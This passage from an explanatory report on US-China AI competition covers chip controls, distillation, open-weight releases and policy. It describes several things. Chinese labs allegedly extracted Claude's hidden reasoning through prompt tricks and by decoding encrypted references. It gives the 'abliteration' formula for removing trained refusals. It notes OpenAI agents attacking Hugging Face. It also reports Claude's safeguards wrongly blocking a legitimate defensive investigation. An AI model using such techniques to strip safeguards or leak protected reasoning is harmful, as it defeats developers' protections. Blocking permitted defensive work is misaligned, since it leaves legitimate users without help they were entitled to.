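The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS calls the rule an extension of existing controls and maintains that the 2023 wording already covered rentals. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about past rentals can be contested. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised companies that the export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that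 power. The announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule.

Within days of the rule taking effect, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg also reported that Asian data centres had spare capacity, which suggests that some had stopped renting to Chinese customers before the 90 days ran out. Moonshot has been accused of training partly on restricted chips in Thailand, and could be affected too if that is true. China's embassy called such claims entirely unfounded.

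The new rule is unlikely to be the only cause of Z.ai's delay. Existing arrangements were still within their 90-day period, and Malaysia had already tightened its own controls. A delayed release doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model, so the delay's effect on the capability lag won't be clear until Z.ai's next models come out.

### Why aren't Chinese models further behind?

If compute matters so much, a 16-fold disadvantage should leave Chinese developers years behind. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, so that developers need a third as much compute each year to get the same result. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would then match the leader's current model after

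ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

Yet Chinese models trailed by only seven months on average from 2023 to 2025.

Part of the answer is that this calculation leaves out the growth in compute. When the leaders' models were only as good as China's are now, the leaders also had much less compute. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the leaders' compute grows fourfold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the two together grow twelvefold:

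ln 16 / ln 12 ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

IFP also estimated a 13-month lag, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. The observed lag is seven months, which leaves a difference of about six months to explain. On the same assumptions, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of about four to one, so Chinese models perform as if their developers had four times as much compute as IFP estimates.

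IFP attributes the remaining difference to distillation, which it estimates saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These estimates fit the gap well, but ChinaTalk warns that there is little evidence to base them on.

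Chinese developers also gain from being second in ways that don't involve American models' outputs. ChinaTalk notes that companies selling training data and practice environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) charge a premium for the newest ones and much less a few months later. A developer that waits can spend the savings on something else. It can also use published research to avoid methods that others have found not to work.

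Another possible explanation for the short lag is that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek has found ways to get more out of limited computing power. But ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because American laboratories can run more experiments and adopt any method that DeepSeek publishes. For efficiency to keep the lag short, Chinese developers would have to keep finding improvements that Americans did not copy.

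Chinese developers may also have more compute than IFP estimates, since little is known about how much they rent. They would need about four times IFP's estimate to explain the whole difference, which seems too much. American companies may also use a larger share of their chips to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute this way in 2025, while developers of open-weight models can leave much of that work to others. This would help explain the short lag if IFP's ratio covers all compute, but not if it covers only training, as Heffernan's description suggests.

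Finally, the true lag may be longer than seven months. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for unreleased American models, and private tests also point to a longer lag. A nine-month lag would correspond to a disadvantage of about six to one, which would leave less to explain.

Together, these explanations can account for the short lag even if compute still matters. The growth of compute explains most of the difference between 2.5 years and the measured lag. Distillation and the other benefits of following probably explain most of the rest, and some of it probably arises because the true lag is longer than the measured one.

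### Do the controls hold China back or speed up its chip industry?

Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it benefits if they have fewer chips. Liang and Lin are more convincing on the same point because they have worked under the restrictions, and both describe limited compute as a serious disadvantage.

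The controls also help American developers directly while chips are scarce. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. So a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China will likely go to another buyer, usually an American one.

Critics of export controls reply that every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia stood to profit from those sales, but some of what he warned about has happened. Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects that receive state money to use only domestic chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. In May 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had largely conceded the Chinese market.

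When the United States offered to sell H200 chips to China, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's push for self-sufficiency, as critics argue, the offer of better chips should have weakened that push. Beijing may have learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers, but in that case relaxing the controls now would not undo the effect.

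The two sides are also partly talking about different controls. Restrictions on AI chips help Huawei by sending it customers who would rather buy from Nvidia, while restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can supply them. A policy that blocked finished chips but allowed sales of the machines would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency much more than the current policy does.

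For now, Chinese production is too small to replace the computing power that export controls take away. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips provide about 50 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that American chips were on course to make up about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. That forecast assumed renting would continue. If the November rule works, the American share will fall, but mostly because China will have less compute in total.

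The controls are therefore widening the gap in compute now, but they are also strengthening a Chinese chip industry that could matter more in the 2030s. How much it will matter depends mainly on whether Chinese companies can make enough high-bandwidth memory and build their own advanced chipmaking machines. They have made some progress on memory but are much further behind on chipmaking machines. Even a less advanced machine that the Shanghai company SMEE announced in 2023 has never gone into use.

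## How much do Chinese developers learn from American models?

Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, and some have described this in published papers. The dispute is over how much this has contributed to their best models. American companies report copying on a huge scale, Moonshot and the Chinese government reject the accusations, and outsiders can't see the records that would settle it. Chinese laboratories have also developed training methods that American developers now use.

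### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model and saves its answers. The developer throws out the bad ones, for example by running code to see whether it works, and trains a second model on the rest. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

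Training changes the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, the training program minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token of the answer, based on everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 90%, that token adds only 0.1 to the loss. If the student gives it 1%, the token adds 4.6, and the program makes a bigger correction.

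A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the model gave to every other possible token, and these carry more information than the chosen token alone. Outsiders who use a closed model usually get only its text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, counts distillation within a company as authorised, along with distillation from open models whose licences permit it.

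A teacher model can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude do this using a list of criteria. The grades could then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

### What a student can pick up

Writing style, tool use and common ways of solving problems transfer well because they are visible in the teacher model's output. The most valuable part of that output is the reasoning, the steps the model writes before answering. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* notes that this reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hide it or show only a summary.

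A student model can acquire much of what its teacher learned through large-scale trial and error without repeating that process, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 paper on R1, its first major reasoning model, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning and 73% after distillation from R1. The distillation used about 800,000 examples, many of which included R1's full reasoning. DeepSeek added that going beyond the teacher might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

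Long tasks are probably harder to learn from another model's transcripts. Filtered transcripts mostly show successful attempts, so a student model that makes a mistake halfway through may reach a situation its examples never covered. This may be one reason Chinese models do worse on long programming tasks, though a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning could have the same effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether a student model can learn abilities that its teacher's answers rarely cover. The Decoder argues that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a student trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such work, which could explain Kimi K3's weak cyber scores. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own experiments, which suggest that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity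 even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Both could be true if learning general reasoning helps a student in every field and specialist examples help more.

Z.ai apparently thought the specialist examples were worth having. Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then allegedly turned to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 was much better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, though Z.ai may have achieved some of that improvement by other means.

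### What American companies report

Anthropic's accusations grew during 2026. In February it attributed 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that Alibaba alone had made 28.8 million, as Tom's Hardware reported. Its September report accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
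|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which is probably where later news reports got "almost 200 million". The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which company copied most intensively. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The June figure for Alibaba was lower partly because it covered April to June and missed July.

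Several companies tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added an instruction to each prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Moonshot and DeepSeek used the coded references that Claude returns when it hides its reasoning, which the customer's software sends back to continue the conversation. The two companies saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text.

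The counts include exchanges that weren't used to copy answers. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The counts also miss some copying, since SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers that had recorded them.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If this is true, anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services may have partly been testing Claude. Testers who run the weights on their own machines avoid the problem. Anthropic does not claim that relaying distorted any published score.

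OpenAI's evidence is weaker. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts beginning in early July to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 matching requests from more than 4,000 users, with peaks on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that the company offered no hard evidence for this. OpenAI also did not say how many attempts succeeded. Moonshot had already released Kimi K3 by the two peak days, so the requests on those days can't have helped to train it.

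The US government makes a stronger claim than the companies do. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Such details can show that a company collected outputs, but not how much its models improved as a result.

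### The public evidence and the denials

Chinese documents provide evidence that doesn't come from American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan described training a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o had written for teams of AI agents.

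Chinese military researchers have done this too. Reuters found the technique in many of the more than 80 military-linked papers and patents it reviewed earlier, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). One army unit had GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that later work could stay inside military networks.

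These papers show that distillation from American models is common in China and that researchers often do it openly. But most of the examples involve small or specialised models, so they are weak evidence of how Alibaba or Moonshot trains its best models.

Independent researchers have also confirmed that hidden reasoning could be stolen. In early July they took encrypted reasoning from leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models and gave it to a weaker model from the same company in each case, which wrote it out in plain text. The Stack reports that research on this method identified Kimi models and GLM-5.2 only as possible beneficiaries.

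In July, Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. The Chinese government has accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies do similar things. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

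Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to one of Reuters' sources, some Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's account logs or the Chinese companies' training data, though Anthropic has explained part of its reasoning. In the February case, for example, information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But even if Anthropic has identified every customer correctly, it can see only what they asked and has to infer most of what they did with the answers. Anthropic also campaigns for chip controls, which look more effective if Chinese progress depends on copying.

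Moonshot's denial and Anthropic's account conflict less than they seem to. A company could collect millions of exchanges, use some of them late in training, and still believe that its own engineering produced most of the model's ability. An anonymous American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work, also anonymous, called it one factor among several.

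### How much is 200 million exchanges?

Suppose that Chinese developers collected 200 million exchanges and that each contained 1,000 tokens of useful text. They would have

200 million × 1,000 = 200 billion tokens

The length is a guess, but the American agencies' description of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" implies a similar length. Coding sessions can be much longer, but many of the exchanges were for grading or cleaning, and the total is divided among several companies.

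This is a very large amount of data for fine-tuning, the stage in which developers adapt a model that already has general knowledge. DeepSeek's successful experiment with R1 used 800,000 examples, and 200 million is 250 times as many. The same data would be a small part of pretraining, the first and largest stage. Even if one company had all 200 billion tokens, they would equal about 1.3% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 and 0.6% of the roughly 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

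Chinese developers therefore still have to build the base model with their own data, engineers and chips. The copied text would mainly help in the later stages of training, where a relatively small amount of good material can greatly improve reasoning and coding, the skills that separate the best models from the rest.

### Methods that came from Chinese laboratories

Developers can't learn how to train a model just by collecting its answers, and Chinese laboratories have published training methods of their own. DeepSeek introduced one of the most widely used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*.

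In reinforcement learning, the training program needs to know whether an attempt was better than expected. The usual approach was to train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well the first would do. GRPO does without the second model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

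Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct attempts. Leaving out the second model saves a lot of memory, which especially helps a company with few chips.

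Developers elsewhere soon adopted GRPO. Nvidia used it for one of its Nemotron models, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it for its open models, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model.

GRPO also shows how invention and distillation can work together. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. A developer can first fine-tune the model on a stronger model's solutions until it sometimes succeeds, then improve it further with reinforcement learning.

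The second method, Muon, began in the United States. It is an optimiser, the rule that sets how a model's weights change at each step of training. The researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced it in 2024 and tested it on fairly small models. Muon treats a layer's proposed changes as a matrix, or table of numbers, that can be split into separate directions of change, each with its own strength. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes their strengths roughly equal, so that the model also learns from the weaker directions.

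Moonshot adapted the Muon optimiser to large models by keeping the weights from growing too large and adjusting the size of each weight update to suit the shape of the matrix. Its paper *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) reports that Muon needed about half as much computation as the standard optimiser to reach the same result. Moonshot then used a further version to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Arcee AI, an American start-up, later trained its Trinity models with Muon.

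These methods are good evidence that Chinese laboratories do more than copy. But American developers can use them too, so the methods are weaker evidence that Chinese invention keeps the capability lag short.

### American products built on Chinese models

American developers can learn from Chinese models more easily than Chinese developers can learn from American ones, because Chinese developers publish their weights. Cursor's developer is the best-known American company to have built on a Chinese model. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company, also trained its INTELLECT-3 model in 2025 on top of one of Z.ai's base models. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help it respond.

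American universities use Chinese models for teaching and research. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, reports that students in a popular Stanford course on reinforcement learning could use only Qwen models for their final projects. The choice made sense because students can't study or change the weights of a closed model, though the article expressed surprise at it.

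Chinese developers use American models mainly to make their own models more capable, whereas American start-ups and researchers use Chinese weights mainly because they are cheap and easy to modify. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from Chinese models, which are weaker than their own. If Anthropic's account is right, some American companies are also paying less for abilities that Chinese developers copied from American models.

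### If the new defences hold

OpenAI and Anthropic made their models much harder to copy in late 2026. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of attempts on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, asks some suspicious users to prove their identity, and stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its thinking.

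These measures protect a model's reasoning better than its answers. Any paying customer can still save the answers, and a developer can switch to distilling a different model. According to a Reuters report summarised by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, Moonshot has started using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to distil. The same report cites stronger defences as one reason for the delay to Z.ai's flagship model.

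If distillation saves Chinese developers as much time as the Institute for Progress estimates, cutting it off completely would nearly double their lag. The effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers would keep the transcripts they already have and their own base models and training methods. Access to American models therefore probably explains a good part of why the lag is months rather than a year or more, but losing it wouldn't put Chinese developers back where they were in 2023.

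The next Chinese flagship models will be a test of this, but the November chip rule came at almost the same time as the new defences, so a wider gap alone won't show which of them caused it. A chip shortage should delay new models or make them smaller, which would weaken them at most kinds of work. Losing American models to learn from should most weaken reasoning, coding and tool use, even in models that are released on time and match their rivals in factual knowledge.

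## Do the two countries release their models differently?

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs and keep the weights private. This difference was still large in late 2026, although companies in both countries had made exceptions and the Chinese government had proposed export licences for the largest models.

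The contrast is fairly new. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites an interview with Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai. He said Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025.

| Model | Country | Who can get it | What outsiders know about its size |
|---|---|---|---|
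| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | China | Anyone, by download since 27 July | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | China | Anyone, by download since 28 August, but not on the standard MIT licence | 753 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Anyone, by download | Roughly 1–2 trillion parameters |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | China | Anyone, by download | 2.4 trillion parameters in one version |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | China | Customers of the service | Not published |
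| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | US | Anyone, by download | Small enough for a personal device |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | Customers of the service | Not published |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | US | Customers of the service, with the strongest cyber functions limited to a small group | Not published |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | US | Selected organisations | Not published |

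Publishing weights reveals a model's size and design, but not how its developer made it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers usually keep their training data and training code private. Z.ai did describe some of GLM-5.3's training. According to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026), AI agents built simulated workstations and programming problems for the model to practise on, and Z.ai ran the process with open-source software.

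Outsiders can also estimate how much compute went into an open model, using the approximation

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI gives 5.8 × 10^24 for the later Kimi K2.5, but has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has none for Z.ai's GLM-5 either, so open weights don't guarantee an estimate.

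### Why give away an expensive model?

Training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), and publishing the weights makes that money harder to earn back.

One reason Chinese developers release their models openly is to win customers abroad. Li said that Z.ai has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to China. Graylin and colleagues found that text and chatbot services earn little in China and that a growing share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from other countries.

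Publishing weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, cloud companies could serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can adjust their hardware and software to a model they can inspect.

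Openness also brings attention. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Researchers may also prefer openness. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians at Moonshot said in May that the research team favoured it, while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed models.

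The Chinese government encourages open release. It made open-source code a priority in its five-year plan of 2021, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Officials also have practical reasons to want open models. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run them offline on confidential data, and no supplier can cut off their access.

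Government support can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese companies make different choices under the same government. ByteDance, for example, keeps its main Doubao models closed. The American pattern suggests that commercial position also matters. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) notes that the leading American laboratories would undercut their own prices by publishing their best weights, while challengers such as Thinking Machines have reasons to publish theirs, as does Nvidia, which sells the chips. In both countries, then, companies tend to keep their models closed if they can already sell access and to open them if they need to attract users. If so, some Chinese developers will probably close their best models once they can earn enough from them. DeepSeek may be an exception, since Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional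 business model and intends to stay open.

### Closed models in China, open ones in the United States

In spring 2026, several Chinese companies seemed to be moving towards the American approach. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. In January, Chinese media had described an argument inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and managers, who cared more about API revenue.

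But neither company stopped publishing strong models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 that summer, and Alibaba released those of Qwen3.8. A Chinese company's closed model isn't necessarily its strongest. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in September 2025, while an open Qwen3 model from two months earlier scored 145.8.

American companies do release open models, but usually ones well below their best. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later. The open model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a gap of about eight months at the recent pace of frontier progress. Meta did something similar in 2026, offering Muse Spark as a service in April and releasing the much smaller Muse Glimmer as an open model in August. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the strongest American open models in July, scored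 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 57.

Meanwhile, American companies have further restricted access to their most capable models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI limits the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department also imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's top models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). After that episode, officials and companies developed ways to judge whether a model threatened national security, Clark wrote in late July.

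One Chinese release came closer to American practice. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying that the model's unexpectedly strong cyber skills required more safeguards first. It published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's German article *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

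Below the frontier, the two countries are becoming somewhat more alike, since both now have companies that release both open and closed models. At the frontier, they are further apart than they were in 2025, because the strongest American models come with more restrictions than before, while the strongest Chinese models are still mostly free to download.

### Who builds on the published weights?

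In 2025, developers downloaded more Chinese open models than American ones for the first time, according to figures from the research organisation RAND and *MIT Technology Review* that Cheung and Wang cite. China's lead is larger among derivatives, which are models that people make by modifying someone else's weights. Roughly 70% of those on Hugging Face now build on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

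These figures depend heavily on definitions. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives in Alibaba's Qwen family, but over 200,000 models if it includes everything tagged "Qwen". A hobbyist who uploads ten compressed versions of the same model adds ten to the count. The 70% figure covers only models that people can modify, so it leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is good evidence of which models developers like to build on, but weak evidence of which country's AI people use most.

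Some American developers draw on Chinese models. Thinking Machines based much of the design of its open model, Inkling, on DeepSeek-V3 and began its post-training with data from Kimi K2.5, according to Counterpoint Research. This makes the open-weight market harder to divide by country than it appears from the download figures.

### The safety argument

A developer can't recall published weights. If someone later finds a dangerous ability, the developer can withdraw its own copy, but everyone who downloaded the model keeps theirs. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this worry at a discussion held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, and added that regulators can't see where modified copies go.

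People who have the weights can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. One common technique, "abliteration", starts by running the model on harmful and harmless requests and comparing its average internal activity in the two cases. The difference gives a direction, *r*, that is closely linked to refusing. The user then changes the relevant weight matrices, *W*, so that they no longer add anything in that direction:

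*W′* = *W* − *r rᵀW*

where *r* has length 1. This takes no new training and far less compute than making the model did. Anthropic's researchers did it to GLM-5.3 and found that the model refused less but could still do most of its normal work, as Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need these models too. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after the July attack because Claude's safeguards had misclassified its investigation as an attempted attack and blocked it. According to a company statement quoted in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, this approach did in hours what would usually take days. The model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, so no sensitive data had to leave the company.

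In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that open models let more people find and fix flaws, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic did not sign. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

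The Hugging Face case shows that general safeguards can get in defenders' way, but a closed developer could partly solve this by giving verified security teams a less restricted version. It couldn't easily give them the same privacy as an open model would, or let outside researchers examine the model's internal workings. There is also less reason to expect open models to help defenders keep up with attackers in biology than in software, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than patching a software flaw, which companies can do within days of finding it.

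### How a lag becomes a date

Suppose an American company builds a model with a dangerous ability and restricts who can use it. If the best Chinese models stay a fairly constant number of months behind and their developers keep publishing weights, the restriction will last only until

date of the American model + capability lag + delay before the weights appear

UK AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months in mid-2026. Claude Mythos Preview dates from April, so with that lag an open model should have matched it between August and November. GLM-5.3, released on 28 August, nearly matched it in Anthropic's tests of writing working attacks. But GLM-5.3 was still much weaker than the best American models on long, multi-stage attacks, so open models can catch up at different times on different abilities. By the same calculation, an open model should match GPT-6 Astra, released in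 September, between January and April 2027.

Those months help only if defenders use them to fix flaws, and UK AISI warned that they have only a "short window".

A safety delay like Z.ai's two weeks adds little to a lag of several months. Slower Chinese progress would matter more, and tighter limits on chips or distillation could cause it.

The ability also spreads less suddenly than the date suggests, because large models need expensive hardware. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of 18 H100 chips. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3, but that is little more than two bits per parameter, so this version of the model is probably weaker. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such weights changes little for China's security, because most people can't run the model at scale and the United States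 already has better ones.

That argument is stronger for individuals than for organised criminals or foreign governments, who can rent hardware. The work can also be cheap. Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two known flaws into a working attack on the Chrome browser. It took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

### Limits under discussion in China

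The Chinese government could stop these releases. Webster infers that officials did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, but he sees the balance between openness and control as unsettled. In the speech where he praised openness, Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable.

Chinese legal scholars had been proposing limits for some time. At the court's discussion in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic technology, but would need a security assessment and export approval for frontier technology, and would generally not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li, another scholar, wants to bar the release of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws, a rule that would already exclude GLM-5.3 if read strictly.

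On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a licence to export a model's weights and core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as covering large or top-ranked models trained on "important data". The compute threshold matches one in a 2023 American executive order, and the commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice.

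No Chinese model was close to the compute threshold; the largest had used about a fifth of it. The parameter threshold is more likely to matter, because Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models already had more than 2 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has said it plans models with 5 to 10 trillion.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect copies of Kimi K3. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for new open-source work, which would let companies export it as soon as they registered the export. Concordia AI headlined its analysis "not the end of open weight". But registration would give officials advance notice of each large release, and they could later make approval harder to get. The draft also leaves a company's apps, websites and APIs outside the controls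 (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*), so a Chinese developer could avoid registration by selling access the way American companies do.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Later that month, Moonshot still released its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as an open-weight model. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change the government's mind. Webster thinks cyber threats to China could too, but doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using open models, because they already monitor the country's internet closely.

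### Limits under discussion in the United States

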